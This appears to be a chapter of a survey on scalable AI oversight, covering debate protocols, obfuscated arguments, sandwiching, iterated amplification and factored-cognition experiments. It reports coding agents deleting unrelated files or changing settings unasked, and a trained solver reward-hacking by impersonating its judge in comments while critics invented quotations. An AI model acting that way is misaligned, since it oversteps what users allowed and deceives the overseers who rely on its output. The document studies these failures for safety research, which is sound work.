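In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues studied how agents that write and run code sometimes go beyond a harmless request, for example by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user never mentioned. They found that a test can easily hide this behaviour by accident. If the prompt lists what the agent may do, the agent can follow the list without working out where the task ends. Removing the list increased the rate of unrequested actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model they compared. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this benchmark, reports that the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. SafeLife had avoided the problem because the agent's task reward did not depend on the green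 cells.

These benchmarks resemble impact measures, but it is unclear whether they derive from them. Both test whether an agent did more than its task required, but the benchmarks compare its actions with what the user permitted, while an impact measure compares the world with a baseline. Deleting a million files at a user's request has a large impact but is authorized. Sending one line to the wrong Sam is a violation even though it changes very little. Permission is also easier to check than impact in an office, where a person has asked for something specific and the software records what the agent does. Checking permission would have been of little use to Armstrong and Levinstein, who wanted protection from harms that nobody had thought to forbid.

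The survey also reports that agents with permissive settings, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. Lindner and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in 2021, in which a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback instead of simply reducing its reward. An impact measure used this way could be fairly crude, because a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary question, but it would still have to detect when an agent was building a helper.

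## Debate: how a counterexample produced a better protocol

Impact measures try to limit the damage an agent can do when nobody has judged its plans. Debate tries to make the plans easier to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems on this game:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
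4. A person reads the debate and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
5. That debater wins, and the other loses by the same amount.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that a faster service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until one of them has no reply, rather than listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob has already shown that Alaska wasn't the best answer. She does best by starting with an answer she can defend against every objection.

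The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that if this was true, honesty would be the winning strategy, systems would learn it in training, and they would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

### What a weak judge could decide in theory

To see how far debate might extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What H can decide about a question q depends on how much the debaters may say:

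- With no debaters, H decides the questions it can answer alone, a class called P.
- If Alice can offer a statement x for H to check, H decides questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), a class called NP.
- If Bob can reply with y, the form is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply.
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially, the form is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). This covers PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

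For example, suppose Alice says that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of these figures must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check whether the final number is prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take 100 rounds.

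But Bob has to know which half contains the error. The theorem assumes optimal play, so it allows both debaters unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to recognise a digit from four or six of its pixels, chosen at random, and made it the judge. One debater then argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, and could not fake a pixel's value.

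| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest wins if the liar must commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The jump in the last column is partly due to the rules, because a judge that hears two committed debaters chooses between two digits instead of ten. But the honest debater got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies. The debaters searched for good moves with full access to the judge instead of being trained, so the experiment showed that honesty had an advantage in this game, but not that training would discover it.

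### What the argument needs

The case for debate has at least five load-bearing assumptions:

- **Judgment:** people decide correctly once the dispute is narrow enough.
- **Evidence:** the debaters can't fake the facts that settle it. They can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.
- **Refutation:** whenever an answer is wrong, an honest debater can lead the judge to an error that the judge will recognise.
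- **Training:** the debaters learn to play well and keep doing so. They might otherwise become honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to the next liar.
- **Competitiveness:** debate doesn't make the systems much weaker.

Without the last assumption, debate might still be safe, but developers would have a reason to use something else. Irving and colleagues wrote at length about judgment because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking majority votes and giving more weight to better judges. However, problems with the refutation assumption emerged before problems with judgment did.

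### People as debaters

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how someone without expertise can get correct answers from experts. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people played every role. The questions were physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, and one debater defended a wrong answer. Whenever the dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules:

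| Trick | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that mislead when put together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Use a vague word and choose its meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Ask the same question again and again | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
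| Exaggerate how certain a claim is | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

Cross-examination saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what was said after that statement. Suppose a debater says that the ball "goes faster". This could mean that it covers more distance per second or completes more circles per minute, and the debater could benefit from waiting to see which meaning helps its case. The copy has to pick one without knowing which will help. If it picks differently from the debater, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination also lets the judge handle a larger class of questions, NEXP, which includes some whose proofs are exponentially long.

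The scoring rule fixes a problem that is easy to miss. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge just rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The honest debater then averages

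0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10,

while the dishonest one averages about −0.18, because it loses so much on the rare occasions when the claim is false.

### Errors that neither debater can find

None of these rules helped with what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has (1) no prime factor below some number X and (2) no prime factor between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater likewise claims that the proof behind the quick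 test must contain a mistake that they can't locate.

The researchers doubted that this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that one argument is much easier to check than the other. But they found they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only about one in 1,000. The debater can therefore argue from false premises without knowing which ones are false.

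Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge checks one. Since neither debater knows which step is wrong, the choice is effectively random, and the judge has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the dishonest debater wins. Checking 100 steps would raise the judge's chance to only 10%.

A severe penalty for a detected error might seem to solve this, but judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly assesses 1% of steps, an entirely correct argument fails 1% of the time, and the obfuscated one fails

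0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%

of the time. A penalty large enough to deter the obfuscated argument would punish the correct one almost as much.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might take too much computation. The new finding was that ordinary people could exploit this in ordinary language. The problem also greatly weakened the complexity result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those whose full proof a debater could write out for the judge to check. They thought the same difficulty applied to iterated amplification.

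### From failure to problem statement

Barnes and Christiano had no fix, but they described the problem in a way that others could work on. A solution had to favour the correct answer whenever a model could find it efficiently, while requiring a manageable number of human judgments and a reasonable amount of computation. They described two cases that a judge must tell apart: a long argument that is correct, although a few errors would have ruined it, and one that looks the same but contains a few errors that nobody can find. They published examples of both kinds of argument from their physics debates.

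They also recorded which distinctions don't work. A judge can't reject all long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments are often like that. Two of their honest examples already had about 30 steps with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side. A judge also can't reject arguments that differ from how the debater reached its answer, because an honest expert may have used an intuition that a layperson wouldn't accept, and then has to construct a different argument for the debate.

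### Writing out the whole argument

Barnes and Christiano had noted that if someone could afford to check every step, both debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a person could look for mistakes. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed a protocol in which the debaters write out the argument but the judge checks very little of it. In its simplest form, it works like this:

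1. Alice gives an answer and writes out every step of an argument for it, making each step small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob reads the argument and names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step.

Obfuscation fails here because Alice can't leave a difficult subclaim unexplained. Bob can find an error by checking the steps one after another, so his work grows with the length of the argument rather than the difficulty of the original question. The protocol is doubly efficient because the judge and the honest debater both need only modest computation. Having vastly more computation doesn't help a dishonest debater.

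The drawback is that somebody has to write the argument. If Alice is an AI system that has changed a large program, she has to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if its own reasoning was short. For instance, if the human version's length is the cube of the AI version's, 1,000 steps become a billion. The 2018 game was appealing because the debaters could skip nearly all of this and go straight to the disputed point.

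### Giving the liar the job of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to breaking questions into parts but gave the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
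4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Alice gains only if she finds a real error in Bob's probabilities. If neither debater can find one, Bob wins.

In the older game, Bob had to find the one hidden error in the 1,000-step argument. Now he can give every step a probability of 99.9%, and Alice has to show that he is wrong about one of them. She doesn't know which step is false either, so she can only guess. If the steps are independent, Bob's probabilities imply that the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

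Unfortunately, Bob could treat an honest Alice the same way. If all 1,000 steps are true, he can still give each one a 99.9% chance of being true and conclude that the argument probably fails. Each estimate is then off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small an error for Alice to demonstrate.

The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the probability of the main claim. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps is not stable. But suppose Alice has three independent pieces of evidence, and any two would be enough. If each is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is 97.2% likely to be true. If each is only 89% likely to be sound, the conclusion is still 96.6% likely, so Bob can't make it look false without being badly wrong about the evidence. For a large program, Alice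 might provide many overlapping tests instead of a single delicate proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument and subclaims that she can settle will beat any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover will beat her on average, even if her argument is obfuscated and unstable. The guarantee against dishonesty therefore holds without stability, but the protocol becomes less useful because it rejects true answers as well as false ones.

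This solves only part of the problem that Barnes and Christiano stated, which was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The new protocol can't do this when the arguments are unstable, so it rejects both. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and a legal or scientific case often depends on a series of steps that are all necessary.

The July 2026 revision of the paper also changed the stability condition itself, to correct an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition. That definition used the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim alone.

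Other theoretical work suggests that debate takes little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces a measure of how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect to decide correctly and shows that the number is very small.

### How to test a judge who doesn't know the answer

An experiment on debate needs a judge who doesn't know the answer and a researcher who does. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested an arrangement that became known as sandwiching, in which the AI system knows more than a group of non-experts and less than a group of experts. The non-experts use the system to answer questions, and researchers check their answers against the experts'. If the non-experts score 50% alone and 80% with the system, and the experts score 90%, the method has recovered (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 75%, of the gap between non-experts and experts. Sandwiching can't directly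 test the case people worry about most, in which no experts know more than the system.

Researchers also need a baseline to compare debate with, and Michael and colleagues introduced one called *consultancy* in 2023. A single consultant argues for an answer, and the judge can question the consultant but hears no opponent. In the usual version, the researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

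Assigning the consultant the correct answer only half the time can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge will be right 80% of the time. Later researchers therefore also used *open consultancy*, in which the consultant defends the answer it prefers.

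### Hidden passages

The earliest large tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people who had read a passage to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole passage, then tried to answer the question. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, although well-chosen excerpts from the passage did. A second turn, in which each side could respond to the other, didn't help significantly either.

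Michael and colleagues let people debate for longer. The debaters could quote from the passage, and the judges saw only those quotes. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the passage can quote what the other debater leaves out. Michael and colleagues found no such benefit when GPT-4 took the debaters' place.

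In 2024 Khan and colleagues got better results with language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Selecting the debaters for persuasiveness also made the judges more accurate. This is encouraging because training on the debate game would also make debaters more persuasive.

All the successful experiments hid the passage from the judge. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, so its gains may come largely from debaters finding the right quotation. Parrish and colleagues' excerpts had helped for the same reason. Finding quotations is useful, but a superhuman system's advantage will often be better reasoning about evidence everyone can see.

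### When nothing is hidden

A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested this in 2024 on questions about mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks than on passages hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer the question alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. They compared this with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

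| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, treating its disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on debate.

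Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. This error is the more important one to reduce in training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the system for being wrong. A single independent criticism produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, which is a little disappointing for the 2018 proposal.

Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability between overseer and system, but success became less likely in every game as the system grew stronger.

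### Human judges with wrong beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the worry about people who already believe the wrong answer. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The study collected 507 human judgments across all conditions.

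Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy was about 50%. Merely confusing people into answering at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%, so only the 7.6 points above that suggest that debate helped them find the right answer. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

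AI judges were less consistent. When the researchers gave them no beliefs in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Panels of AI judges helped only if they were diverse. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

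People's verdicts also depend on how debaters present their arguments, not just on the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation shifted the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

### Training on the game

Most of these experiments tested whether a judge does better after reading a debate. But the proposal was to *train* systems on the game, which gives them thousands of chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes such training at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's judgments replace human ratings.

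The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model trained on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution's final answer was right without seeing the correct answer. In the baseline, the solver only tried to convince the judge. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which got more reward whenever the solver got less.

The baseline solver soon learned to cheat by writing comments in which it impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained such comments, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy didn't collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a solver that learned from the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the collapse matters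 more than the 2.1-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. When the solver could rebut the critic, it became nearly as accurate with this judge as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. At least for training and for very weak judges, this result qualifies Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals are unnecessary.

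In early runs of debate training, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of up to 150 words. They say that debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. A similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, made solvers more accurate but also produced critics that won with spurious objections.

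The most worrying result for the 2018 claim came from a separate test, in which Kenton and colleagues gave a critic the correct verdicts in training and rewarded it for convincing the judge of them. The critic improved only slowly, although another version easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Convincing this judge of the truth was evidently harder than recognizing it. With the weakened judge, ordinary critics invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often failed to detect them.

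All of this was in mathematics, where the researchers could measure accuracy afterwards. On questions of value or research strategy, persuasive nonsense may be much harder to tell from good reasoning.

### Debate inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The sketch that Buhl and colleagues published in 2025, whose restriction to low stakes came up earlier, gives debate a definite place in such an argument. A developer has to defend four claims:

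1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system won't become much less honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim, and only under further assumptions. Debaters must not be able to win with obfuscated arguments, and the sketch relies on a protocol with a stability condition to prevent this. People's judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough. Training must come close to the best play and explore enough possible arguments, since a system that never tries the honest strategy can't learn that it wins.

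Dividing the argument this way shows which evidence is relevant to each claim. The 2026 correction to the definition of stability affects only the second claim. Liu and colleagues' results also affect only the second, because they concern the quality of human judgment. Kenton and colleagues' training runs are relevant to the first claim and partly to the second, since they show that a system can get better at winning without getting better at telling the truth. Experiments with a fixed set of questions provide little evidence about the third.

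The most lasting part of the 2018 proposal is its mechanism, in which an opponent of similar ability, rewarded for finding mistakes, points a weaker judge to a claim small enough to check. The debaters no longer need to be equals with rival answers. In recent work, one usually proposes and the other criticises or estimates, much as programmers review each other's code. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie now holds only under conditions on the argument, the judge and the debaters' computing power.

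Even a perfect debate can use only the knowledge that a debater can unpack for the judge, and prover-estimator debate also requires the unpacked argument to be stable. These limits rule out the larger hope that only the models' own abilities, and not supervision, would limit what people could safely ask of them.

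## Decomposition-based oversight: what outlived iterated amplification

In debate, a weak judge examines only the step of an argument that two systems dispute, whereas iterated amplification assigns each step to somebody who can manage it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Developers could train a model on the long-term results of such designs, but each new result would take about ten years to arrive.

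Their method trains a model on answers that a person has put together with the model's own help:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions, such as which design costs less and which routes each would serve badly.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer directly.
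5. The person takes on harder questions with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it doesn't help the person, and it learns only to copy answers to easy questions. Those answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. The person working with copies of the model needs to do only a little better than one copy alone, because any advantage gives the model something to learn.

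Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero improve through a similar loop, but the rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no equivalent rule for scoring answers. Whether an answer is good depends on how the person weighs the subanswers, for instance how much disruption during construction a faster service is worth. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn these value judgments as it became more capable.

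### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano described an ideal version of the loop, which he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer a question if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

If everybody asks b subquestions and the tree stops d levels below the top, the number of people in it is

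1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

With ten subquestions each and five levels below the top, the tree needs 111,111 people. If each works for a day, one question takes about 304 years of labour. The training loop avoids this by building one level at a time. After the first round, a perfect imitator would match one unaided person. Each later round would add a level, so the model would match the whole tree after six rounds, although no round involved more than one person and ten calls to the model.

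The case for building AI systems this way needs at least four claims:

1. People can split hard questions into parts that somebody can answer while knowing little about the rest.
2. Small errors in the parts don't add up to a wrong answer.
3. If the person and the models are trying to help, so is the team they form, and so is the model that learns to imitate the team.
4. The result costs little in performance or money compared with ordinary training.

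The claim about errors is plausible if the steps are checked. If an answer depends on 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, and nobody checks them, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If three independent copies do each step and the majority wins, a step fails about 0.03% of the time and the whole answer is right about 97% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because copies of one model often make the same mistake.

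### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small problems from computer science. In one, the model sees a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. Twenty moves are just ten moves followed by another ten, so the question splits into two easier ones:

σ²⁰(x) = σ¹⁰(σ¹⁰(x)).

Here σ(x) is the item's position after one move. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, and a second model learned to imitate that program so the researchers could call the program less often.

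The loop solved all five problems almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while the loop called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem. Errors built up slightly, so answers were a little less accurate for questions that needed one more level of splitting. The procedure for finding the shortest path through a network limited this by generating two candidate next steps, discarding any that the network ruled out, and keeping the one that seemed closer to the destination.

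This is good evidence that the loop can run stably without a supply of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues said it provided no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. It also couldn't test the claim about alignment, because the model had no one to mislead and nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In March 2018, some months before that paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up his objections to Christiano's approach, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky warned that he couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for Christiano's view and might be attacking a misunderstanding of it.

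Yudkowsky first questioned whether a system made of good parts must itself be good. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies in Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky imagined a similar bureaucracy of decent people who each work for one day and see only their own task. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. If together they invent an advanced method for training neural networks that none of them could understand in a day, none of them can tell whether the bureaucracy is using it for good or ill, so their decency cannot affect the result.

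Christiano replied that he had never relied on good parts making a good whole. In his view, systems become misaligned because something inside them optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He accepted that if the bureaucracy ended up searching for whatever its members would approve of, the original problem would return.

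Yudkowsky found imitation more promising. Suppose developers reward a program for solving Rubik's cubes. They can check that it solves them, but can't easily check that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would do only what that person would do. But exact imitation is very hard. Yudkowsky thought it would be harder to build a program that plays Go indistinguishably from the old master Shusaku than one that beats him. Developers would need a dangerously capable system before they could begin. Even then, an imitation good enough to fool an examiner could still differ from the person in ways the examiner can't detect.

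Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on exact imitation. He hoped instead for *informed oversight*, in which a smarter overseer with some view into a weaker model's thinking notices when an action has harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes this kind of oversight in the scheme, with the person who has access to the model also inspecting the model whenever training changes it.

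They disagreed less about cost. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano's earlier idea of training a million different predictors and throwing out the unfaithful ones, which would make the system a million times more expensive. Christiano had since become pessimistic about the idea, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

The exchange left the third claim much weaker. It now also required that the team never run a harmful search and that an overseer catch what imitation gets wrong, and nobody knew how to ensure either. Yudkowsky thought the scheme could work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano thought the difficulties were real but that any other approach would face most of them too. He attributed part of their disagreement to the question of how far thinking can be split into pieces, which he wanted to settle by experiment.

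### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a research non-profit, took up that question. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. People can test this without machine learning by playing the part of the models.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an early attempt at decomposition, made in autumn 2018 with the Ought team's input. In it, 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems, each of which would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to somebody who had never seen the problem. The players solved four of the problems. In the longest chain, a one-line bug survived until the 41st and last player because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

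The result is weaker evidence than it seems. The players spent 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem, so a solo programmer would also have run out of time on some problems. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made progress when an earlier player had left a task they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

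Ought (2020) then ran a more careful experiment on judging arguments. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw only one step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method rejected the claim if any step looked unlikely. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, of which 24 were true.

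| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step each | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The method clearly did better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the judgments. With other reasonable cut-offs, only 60% of the claims the full method accepted were true.

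Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and many didn't notice when evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The full review made this clear, but no short quotation did, and the expert rebutting the claim could only use quotations. Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but is "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words to help.

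The researcher Wei Dai later commented on Owain Evans's (2020) *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, asking what had happened to the planned follow-ups, since he could find none and didn't think the results were conclusive. He seems right about the results. The experiments found no limit to what people can split up, but they did find that splitting is a skill and that context often matters in ways nobody notices when removing it.

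Early language models had trouble too. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* describes a GPT-3-era test on nested arithmetic in which mistakes became more common as the nesting got deeper. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too complex for the model, which is a different failure from occasional mistakes on many easy steps. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so only the distinction between these two failures is still useful.

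### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied decomposition to summarising novels, a task that ordinary people care about. They cut each novel into passages short enough for GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. GPT-3 summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one remained. At every level, people who hadn't read the book wrote summaries or compared two written by the model. Asking people to read whole books would have made each piece of feedback more than 50 times as expensive.

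The summaries were sensible, but they matched human quality for only about 5% of books. Many left out important details or missed the wider context. The best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions the health-care law and the killing of Osama bin Laden but not his childhood, his marriage or his years in the Senate. As with the film reviews, some of what matters in a long text isn't in any single passage. Wu and colleagues found that showing the model its summaries of earlier passages helped, so the version that worked didn't fully split the task into independent parts.

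The project tested the first claim only in part, because a fixed rule divided the text and neither people nor models had to think of good subquestions. Its stated aim was better oversight, and it did let people supervise work they had no time to check in full. The tree of summaries also got around a limit on how much text GPT-3 could read at once. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so developers no longer need the tree for that, but it still lets a reader trace a doubtful sentence in the summary back to the passage it came from.

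Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary on its own merits and never passed reward from one part of the tree to another, a training detail that turned out to matter more than the summaries. A model summarising chapter three therefore received no reward for making the final summary look good.

### Model-written critiques

A person who evaluates an answer can also get help with just one subquestion, which is what is wrong with the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise part of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the model describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The same model did both tasks, so any information it had about mistakes in its summaries was also available when it wrote the critiques.

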